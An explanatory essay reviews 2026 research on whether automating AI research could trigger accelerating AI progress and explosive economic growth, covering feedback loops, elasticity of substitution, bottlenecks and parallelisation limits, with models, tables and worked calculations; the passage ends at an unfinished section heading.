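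Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That is rapid adoption, but the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

### Which tasks are left for people

Research consists of many tasks, and AI may take over some of them long before others. According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), how much this would speed up research depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

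If a project has two halves that each take a year, and AI does the first half instantly, the project takes one year instead of two. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 0.5, which is about what Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated for the typical field in a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But they compared teams of different people, so their estimate may not apply to people and machines.

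Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States. If everything in the other third became infinitely productive, research would go 1.5 times as fast, assuming an ε of 0.5. If the laboratory also moved the money it saved into the remaining tasks, research would speed up by another factor of 1.5, to 2.25 times its original speed. If AI could improve only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest involve things like buildings and particle accelerators, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

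Much larger gains require machines to take over tasks that people do now.

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over (percent) | Greatest possible speed of research (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 |
| 25 | 4 |
| 50 | 9 |
| 80 | 56 |
| 90 | 225 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that machines are infinitely good at everything they do. They also describe only the initial jump, part of which fades if ideas get harder to find. If people still do half of the tasks, no amount of machine intelligence could make research ten times as fast.

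Benjamin Jones is fairly optimistic about AI as a source of ideas. In a talk included in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he compared research to walking down a long corridor and choosing which doors to open. Each person knows only a short stretch of the corridor, while an AI system has read about nearly all of it. Google DeepMind's GNoME system, for example, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew.

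But somebody still has to make each material and test it. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but this is only an early step in designing a drug. Economists' statistical software does in seconds what would take a lifetime by hand, yet Benjamin Jones doubts that economics now advances ten times as fast. He expects AI to make the most difference in fields like software, where all the work already happens on a computer.

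### What AI did in research in 2026

Mathematics is another such field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. These results are strong evidence that AI can do much of the work of solving a problem once it has been stated. They are weaker evidence about the rest of a mathematician's job, because other people wrote the test questions.

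Suppose a mathematician spends one day a week solving problems she has already stated precisely, and the other four choosing questions, reading and writing. If AI solved those problems instantly and for free, she could do at most 25 percent more research in a week.

A high test score can also make a system look more dependable than it is. Benjamin Jones points out that an exam adds up the right answers, so 98 percent is an excellent result, but a rocket missing 2 percent of its parts doesn't fly. Similarly, a research report with one serious mistake may be worthless until somebody finds the mistake.

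Results from AI research itself are more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues draw on the system cards, or technical reports, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, AI models generally did better than people who had 8 to 40 hours. But the models solved few of the complex debugging problems.

An AI system can tackle an optimisation problem by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best, but there is no such score to guide someone who wants to know why a program fails. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help most with the parts of research where results are easy to check. It can already replace days of a person's work in those parts.

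Judgement about what to work on is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra, who studied four attempts by AI systems to do research on their own and found weaknesses both in judgement and in carrying out the work.

AI's weakness in judgement may not last. In a comparison by Anthropic, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and good decisions are only one part of research.

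### From finished tasks to productivity

None of these results measures how AI affects productivity. That would require comparing what a research group achieves with and without AI for the same total cost, including the time people spend setting problems and checking answers. A mathematics test score doesn't include this comparison. Comparing AI models with people given 8 to 40 hours is more informative, but it leaves out the work of turning a research question into a problem that can be scored. Anthropic's comparison covers research decisions but not finished research.

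Benjamin Jones suggests a more direct test of productivity, which would split a field's research into tasks and record how many correct results a dollar buys from AI and from people on each one. The overall score would give most weight to the tasks that AI does badly, because those hold back the rest. As an example of such a split, PaperBench divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

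Surveys address the question more directly, but they rely on people's own impressions. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and staff at Anthropic said about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. They also cite an influential 2025 experiment in which AI made experienced programmers less productive, though with much older models. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the extra code doesn't necessarily make the software better.

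Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up one person's work would overstate its effect on research. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes her coding four times as fast, a week's work takes five-eighths of a week, so she gets 1.6 times as much done. If her experiments then have to wait for the company's chips, the gain is smaller still.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so a company could vary only the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If managers expected little from either one alone but much more from both, that would suggest a low ε, meaning that a company with millions of AI researchers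 would still have to wait for its experiments.

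## Could automating AI research alone speed up the whole economy?

Compute is likely to replace people early in AI research, because nearly all of the work happens on a computer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems completed 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. If AI systems come to do all AI research, better AI would mean more and better AI researchers, who would then produce better AI. Even at today's pace of software improvement, the number of automated researchers would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

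This feedback works through effective compute, which AI research can raise in three ways. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If those researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the computing, the chips can immediately run 20,000. If they design a chip that is twice as fast, the company can also run 20,000, but only after a factory has made the new chips. And if AI systems help build and run chip factories, the company can have more chips.

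Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each of these loops could keep progress accelerating by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, based on judgement rather than measurement. The software loop has the lowest odds but is the fastest, because chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

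### The software loop

If AI systems do all software research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to the efficiency of the software, A. Jones's equation for ideas then becomes

growth rate of A = c · A^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. Better software adds to research effort, which λ measures, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, which β measures. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. (Jones's threshold, where α reaches β, has the same form.) If growth starts at the rate g₀ and r is above 1, software efficiency reaches infinity after

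1/(β · (r − 1) · g₀)

years, unless something outside the equation stops it.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example using Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give an r of about 1.39. Software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. But each doubling raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months, the second 3.0 and the third 2.3. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would take about 17 months in total.

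A λ of 1.40 is unusually high, since it means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the singularity would be almost four years away. The date is even more sensitive to r, as the following figures show for a β of 1.

| r | Years to a singularity if software efficiency starts by doubling every 4.5 months | If it starts by tripling every year |
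|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 | 18 |
| 1.15 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but a study of computer chess found 0.83. With an r of 0.83, the loop would eventually die out, but it could still produce a very large burst of progress first. If software efficiency initially doubled every 4.5 months, progress would take about three years to slow to half its original pace, and by then efficiency would have risen almost 60-fold.

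The equation also assumes that each improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, a company may first have to train a new model, which can take three months or more. Li and colleagues prove that any such fixed delay rules out a singularity in their models, though progress still speeds up enormously. With an r of 1.39 and a three-month delay, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every six months, so software would go from a thousand times better than at the start to about a million times better in six months.

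### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The paper calls this technological feedback. The model also includes economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research. The paper defines growth as explosive if it keeps accelerating, whatever its rate, and finds that this happens when the two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

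With a single sector, the condition is that r exceeds 1, but with two, the links between them also matter. Suppose AI does all software research, where λ is 0.8 and β is 1, and 5 percent of chip research, where λ is 1 and β is 0.2 (Jones's estimate for Moore's Law). Both sectors use the same effective compute, so progress in either one helps research in the other.

| A 1 percent increase in | Effect on the yearly addition to software efficiency (percent) | Effect on the yearly addition to chip performance (percent) |
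|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Chip performance | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Cunningham and colleagues explain Davidson and colleagues' condition for acceleration: in a table showing how strongly each sector affects itself and the others, the dominant eigenvalue must be above 1. This number measures how strongly all the links reinforce one another. Software's effect on itself is 0.80 and that of chips is 0.85, so neither sector would accelerate alone, but the whole table's dominant eigenvalue is 1.03, so they would accelerate together.

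Adding up the gains from software and chip research gives the same answer in this example. If effective compute rises by 1 percent and stays there, software efficiency gains r percent, here 0.8, before the rising difficulty of finding ideas cancels out the extra effort. In chip research r is 5, but AI does only 5 percent of the work, so chip performance gains 0.25 percent. Together these gains raise effective compute by another 1.05 percent, slightly more than the initial 1 percent, so the next round will be larger still.

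The economic feedback adds one more term. Suppose that 1 percent more effective compute raises output by φ (phi) percent. If companies invest a constant share of output in chips, the number of chips eventually rises by φ percent too. Growth accelerates if

α_S · r_S + α_C · r_C + φ > 1,

where α_S and α_C are the shares of software and chip research that AI performs, and r_S and r_C are the values of r in the two sectors.

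Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. So little automation elsewhere could matter partly because ideas for chips have been getting harder to find only slowly. Automating 5 percent of chip research therefore adds 0.25 to the sum. In a field with a β of 3, Jones's figure for the whole American economy, automating the same share would add less than 0.02.

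The sum also shows which assumptions matter most. The cases below leave out the economic feedback.

| | Software | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all software research (r_S = 1.1) and 5% of chip research (r_C = 5) | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| AI does only 90% of software research | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| AI does 90% of software research and no chip research | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| AI does all software research, but r_S is 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
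| As in the line above, and r_C is 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The r_C value of 5 comes from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors. If approaching atomic limits raised β for chips from 0.2 to 1, most of the help from chip research would disappear.

A total above 1 does not determine when a singularity would arrive. In the case with a total of 1.05, it would be about fifty years away, even if software efficiency were initially doubling every 4.5 months and chip performance every 17 months. A singularity within six years therefore requires strong enough feedback and sectors that are already improving fast enough, as well as a total above 1. In the software loop alone, lowering r from 1.15 to 1.05 delays the singularity from six years away to eighteen.

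### When people still do part of the research

The calculation assumes that research tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily, which leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds even with bottlenecks, as long as machines take over tasks fast enough.

Benjamin Jones uses an elasticity of substitution (ε) of about 0.5 for research. At exactly 0.5, if people still do half of the tasks, research can go at most four times as fast as with people alone, however good the machines are at the other half. The limit is 16 times if people do a quarter of the tasks, and 64 times if they do an eighth. So if machines take over half of the remaining tasks every year, the limit rises fourfold every year and need not stop research from accelerating. But if automation stalls with a quarter of the tasks left, the limit stays at 16 times. Chan and colleagues point out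 that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to estimate whether automation is fast enough. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. The paper argues against the usual treatment of research effort as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures.

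Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of 10,000 more. If AI can do only half of the tasks, human labour on the other half limits research effort to the equivalent of 4,000 people (with ε at 0.5), no matter how efficient the software becomes. If AI learns to do every task but doesn't become more efficient, research effort stays at the equivalent of 11,000 people, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress can keep accelerating only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

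The paper then calculates a version of r for efficiency and another for capability. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of their continuous growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, the paper uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. After removing the part of this growth that came from more training compute, it gets a ratio of 3.45.

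| Result in 200,000 simulations | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so progress accelerates | 49 |
| Only capability fast enough | 37 |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7 |
| Neither fast enough | 7 |

The 49 percent depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. The paper's analysis is also narrower than that of Davidson and colleagues, because it holds the stock of chips fixed and leaves out better chip designs and extra investment. If efficiency fell slightly short, progress in chips might make up the difference.

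The estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten or more. One estimate, based only on gains that were the same for small and large models, is about 9 percent a year, which would give a ratio of roughly 0.1. This low figure matters because most gains in training efficiency have been larger for larger models, and a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot keep training larger ones. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found improvements that help larger models more because their companies were buying more compute every year, and that they might have looked for other improvements if compute had been fixed.

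### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues start from current AI research and ask how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next one. Under this approach, even a partly automated laboratory could pass the threshold if each new model helped it enough.

They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

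1. A 1 percent increase in research effort raises software efficiency by about 1 percent in the long run, because both have been tripling each year.
2. A 1 percent increase in software efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. An extra point on the index raises research effort by some unknown percentage.

The feedback sustains itself if each extra point raises productivity by more than about 15 percent, but the actual figure is unknown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at 9 percent per point over those 16 points. Reaching 15 percent per point would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

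The fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be well below 9 percent. But it is an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing.

| Growth in software efficiency (factor per year) | Gain in research effort needed per index point (percent) |
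|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42 |
| 2.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 7 |

The published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include all four growth factors. If the tenfold estimate is right, 9 percent per point would already be enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their conclusion that this is not yet happening therefore depends on two numbers, and a plausible change in either could reverse it.

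Passing the threshold may also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only the first. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that step, training would still need half as much compute as before, and progress would stall until someone improved the second step. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on the same chip.

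### How many researchers can work at once

All of these models assume that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however much effort there was to begin with. With a λ of 0.5, for example, 10,000 times as much effort makes progress 100 times as fast, whether a company starts with ten researchers or ten million. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to think of a change, make it and test it before planning the next one.

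Two things limit how much extra chips and researchers can speed up AI research. Some computations can't start until earlier ones have finished, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment faster. Researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results, because without coordination a million AI researchers might all find the same improvement.

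Trammell therefore adds another ingredient, "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. It could be a system for coordinating teams of AI agents, or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together.

The effect can be large in the software loop. If r is 1.4, β is 1 and software efficiency starts out tripling every year, the singularity is 2.3 years away. That wait stays the same if each 1 percent improvement in software lets a company use at least 1 percent more researchers. If the company can use only 0.8 percent more, the effective r falls to 1.12 and the wait rises to about 7.6 years. At 0.7 percent, the effective r is 0.98 and progress no longer accelerates.

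Automated researchers might be much easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy can start with everything its predecessors learned, while a new employee needs months of training. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. AI systems currently think much more alike than people do, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than people.

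Past growth rates can't show where the limit lies. Trammell thinks research has mostly been limited by a shortage of researchers, so the difficulty of using more of them at once seldom mattered. That difficulty could start to matter when their number grows a thousandfold in a few years.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

AI companies have begun to publish figures on automation, but these don't measure how much automating AI research speeds up further AI progress. By mid-August 2026, for example, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. An agent could get much more or much less done in a day than a person, and the figure doesn't show whether the agents' work made the next model improve faster.

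A better measure of how fast efficiency grows would be more useful. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, this rate accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations in the fifth where efficiency grows slowest, and in 85 percent of those in the fifth where it grows fastest. Companies could measure the rate by recording how much compute they need each year to run AI at a fixed level of performance. To find out whether the gains depend on scale, they would have to repeat the measurement with models of several sizes.

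Trammell proposes an experiment to test how much running AI research in parallel speeds it up. A company would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and compare how far each group got in the same short period. If 10,000 agents made little more progress than 1,000, the company could give them better tools for coordination and see whether the extra agents then helped more. Because every group would have the same starting point and little time, the experiment would help to separate the effect of duplicated effort from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

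The six-year result also needs evidence from outside software, particularly on how much of chip research AI can do and how quickly chip improvements are getting harder to find.

An acceleration may be difficult to recognise even while it is happening. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5 percent chance of error. In a version of their example where each improvement makes software 10 percent better, the observer would need to see about 29, which would take about 11 of the 17 months before the singularity. The calculation assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows exactly what kind of acceleration to look for. Real observers mostly see finished models, months later, so they would probably need longer.

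### From faster AI progress to faster GDP growth

AI progress can accelerate without any effect on GDP. In the above condition for accelerating growth, the software term alone can exceed 1 even if φ, the effect of effective compute on output, is zero. AI systems would then keep getting better at improving AI systems, while the economy would produce the same goods as before.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a less extreme version, in which AI improves quickly at narrow abilities, such as making training cheaper, but slowly at the broad abilities that most jobs require. The software loop needs only the narrow abilities. Automatic checks help AI with mathematics and programming, but there are no such checks for managing a building site, and cheaper training doesn't make data about building sites accumulate faster. Narrow progress could still lead to broader abilities, for example if AI researchers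 discovered how to make models learn a new job from only a few examples.

New technology outside AI may also be slow to arrive. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far better than people at every kind of thinking might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time. Without faster progress in other technologies, AI research would raise GDP mainly through the work AI systems do.

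Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year, but they may be underestimating systems that are improving quickly.

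The economic feedback can work inside AI companies before it shows up in GDP. Their revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and investors have been willing to provide much more money than the companies take in as revenue. A company can use both to buy chips that improve its AI, even if output in the rest of the economy has barely changed. AI progress can therefore speed up without faster GDP growth, but only for a while, since spending on AI can't outgrow GDP forever.

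Governments may also have reasons to put research ahead of general prosperity. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, an online post, argues that even if automating work throughout the economy would add more to growth than automating research, automating research on AI, chips and weapons would add more to a country's power. Competition, it argues, would therefore push governments to automate that research first. Any compute used to design weapons would be unavailable for work that raises living standards.

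The eventual gain in GDP depends on what share of the economy's work AI can do and how well that work can substitute for the rest. Suppose AI does 5 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by importance, and the amount of work it does rises a thousandfold in ten years. In Zeira's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, output rises by 41 percent. That adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth and would shorten the doubling time of world GDP from 23 years to about 11 for that decade. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same thousandfold increase raises output by only 5 percent over the ten years.

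## What could hold growth back when compute is plentiful?

Even a huge increase in the work that AI does may barely raise output if the elasticity of substitution (ε) between that work and other inputs is low, because the other inputs become bottlenecks. Many economists regard such bottlenecks as a serious limit on growth, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to them.

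### Why cheap work stops raising output

Economists describe bottlenecks with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Take again an economy of 100 workers, half of them farming and half nursing. If F is the amount of farming work and N the amount of nursing work, output is

Y = [½ · F^((ε−1)/ε) + ½ · N^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)).

With an ε of 0.5 this simplifies to

Y = 1/(½/F + ½/N),

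and as ε approaches 1 it turns into the square root of F · N, which is Zeira's formula for two equally important tasks. Fifty farmers and fifty nurses produce an output of 50 in both cases.

Now suppose machines take over all the farming and do a thousand times as much of it at almost no cost.

| | Output if ε = 0.5 | Output if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 times as much farming, 50 nurses | 100 | 1,581 |
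| 1,000 times as much farming, farmers retrain as nurses | 200 | 2,236 |
| 1,000,000 times as much farming, farmers retrain as nurses | 200 | 70,711 |

With an ε of 0.5, output doubles, or quadruples if the farmers retrain, and then it stops rising.

This happens because spending shifts from farming to nursing. Each accounts for half of spending at first. With an ε of 0.5 and the original 50 nurses, food becomes so cheap that it accounts for only 0.1 percent of spending, and nursing for nearly all the rest. Further progress in farming then improves only a thousandth of the economy. With an ε of 1, farming would still account for half of spending.

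William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of GDP, while many services improved slowly and grew as a share. Aghion and colleagues combine Baumol's idea with automation. In their model, the share of income that goes to machines rises when machines take over more tasks and falls when the things machines make get cheaper. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of people's remaining tasks every year, yet people still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks they still do are expensive.

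Whether the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect depends on how automation happens. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at a task as firms collect data on it, and firms direct capital towards the tasks with the least data. In this model, the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect even when tasks are poor substitutes, so capital's share rises.

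Computers provide some evidence that ε is below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income earned by computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, because prices fell faster than use grew. The AI investment boom may push that share up again, but that wouldn't prove that ε is high, since computers are also taking on tasks they couldn't do before.

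### What past automation implies for the future

Jones and Tonetti use the CES formula, with many tasks instead of two, to work out where American productivity growth came from. For private business between 1950 and 2023, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Part of this growth came from people concentrating on fewer tasks. By ChatGPT's estimate, machines took over 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year. With an ε of 0.3, this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points.
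3. That leaves about −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and for everything else except machines.
4. TFP still grew by 1.2 percent a year, so better machines must explain the rest. Machines earned about 35 percent of income, which means their productivity grew about 3.6 points a year faster than people's:

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6.

The gap is at least 3.2 points in all the sectors studied and at least 9.5 points in computer manufacturing, if the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task.

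The calculation leaves out gains from schooling, which statisticians count separately, so the small improvement in people is less surprising than it may seem. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduate would be than one from 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

In this accounting, most of the gain from automation comes after machines replace workers, as the machines keep improving. A shop replaces a cashier with a checkout machine once the two cost the same, say 20 dollars an hour, so it saves nothing at first. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the cashier's, the machine costs about 30 percent less than a cashier for the same work after ten years.

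Jones and Tonetti then consider an extreme case in which some part of today's work becomes free and unlimited. If that work now accounts for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

| Work that becomes free | Share of spending (percent) | Gain in output if ε = 0.2 (percent) | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
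| Half of all labour | 33 | 11 | 19 | 50 | 238 |
| Half of everything | 50 | 19 | 35 | 100 | 700 |

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes a similar calculation from a recent article by Jones. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent, which matches the table's figure for an ε of 0.2.

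These gains are small partly because the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed. If the people and equipment that used to do the work that has become free could do the remaining work equally well, output would rise by up to 138 percent instead of 19 percent. Some of them couldn't, since not every accountant would make a good electrician, for example, so the actual gain would probably lie between these two figures.

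For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which new ideas improve machines and machines help find new ideas. The March 2026 version has two main cases. If automation continues as it has in American private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

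In newer results that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040, a doubling time of five to six years. The fast case describes an economy that has already sped up, so it isn't a forecast. In the March version, it starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate.

The results for the distant future depend heavily on ε. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation with a number that is approximately

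(0.5 + x/(1 − ε))/3.

Here 0.5 is how fast they assume people improve at their tasks, in percent a year, x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 is the growth of total output. Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if the number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1.

| ε | Machines' productivity growth minus people's (points a year, at least) | Strength of feedback | Eventual growth in income per person (percent a year) |
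|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.30 | explodes |

The feedback figure for an ε of 0.3 comes from the full model and the other two from the approximation, with x at 1.7 and population growing by 1 percent a year. An economy could take a very long time to reach these rates. In the case that ends at 19 percent, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075.

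Jones and Tonetti also consider tasks that machines may never learn, such as caring for a patient with dementia overnight. If 5 percent of tasks stay with people forever, unlimited output of everything else raises total output 3.6-fold with an ε of 0.3, or 20-fold with an ε of 0.5. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. But if automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks almost the same for about 75 years whether or not machines eventually learn every task.

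Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that this history is a poor guide to AI, because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that can learn many kinds of work. The post predicts that by around 2030 robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person, so people will no longer be the bottleneck and ε will cease to matter. It expects growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The point about the data is reasonable, since a long average can't reveal a recent change. But a low ε would still matter after people had stopped being the bottleneck, because whatever became scarce next would hold output back in the same way.

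### Could growth pass 10 percent within 15 years?

Jones's projections depend on one model. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue more broadly that growth above 10 percent a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. They nonetheless call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way.

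They suggest starting from levels instead of growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Growth of 10 percent a year for 15 years would make people about four times as rich. If growth took a few years to pick up, it would then have to exceed 10 percent to reach the same level in the same 15 years. Looking at levels is a good check on careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence that incomes can't quadruple. At its 2008–17 pace, China's income per person would triple in 15 years, although China could copy methods that other countries already used.

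Moll and Imas agree that growth theory permits an explosion. They show that a standard textbook model produces one with harmless-looking numbers. Their objection is that five assumptions would all have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value.
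5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If each of the five had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only 17 percent. But they are probably not independent, since AI that could automate most work could presumably automate much research too.

The fifth assumption may also be unnecessary. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review nine objections to very fast growth and point out that automation can raise output enormously in a short time. Even a one-time gain is very fast growth if it arrives within a few years. The figures below show how much the timing matters in the example where half of all work becomes free. They assume that everyone who did that work moves to the other half and is equally good at it.

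| ε | Output afterwards (before = 1) | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years (percent) | If it takes 15 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 19 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 22 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 32 | 9.7 | 4.7 |

Ordinary growth would add about 2 percentage points. If the change takes 15 years, total growth exceeds 10 percent only with an ε of 0.5. If it takes five years, growth is well above 10 percent even with the lowest ε. Moll and Imas's position is therefore much easier to defend if automation is slow, whatever the value of ε.

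Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model called GATE in which growth can exceed 20 percent once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. The low threshold surprised Epoch AI, but the same arithmetic makes it plausible. With an ε of 0.5, output would double if 30 percent of all work became free and the people who had done it moved to the remaining work. If that doubling took four years, output would grow about 20 percent a year.

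### How fast automation can spread

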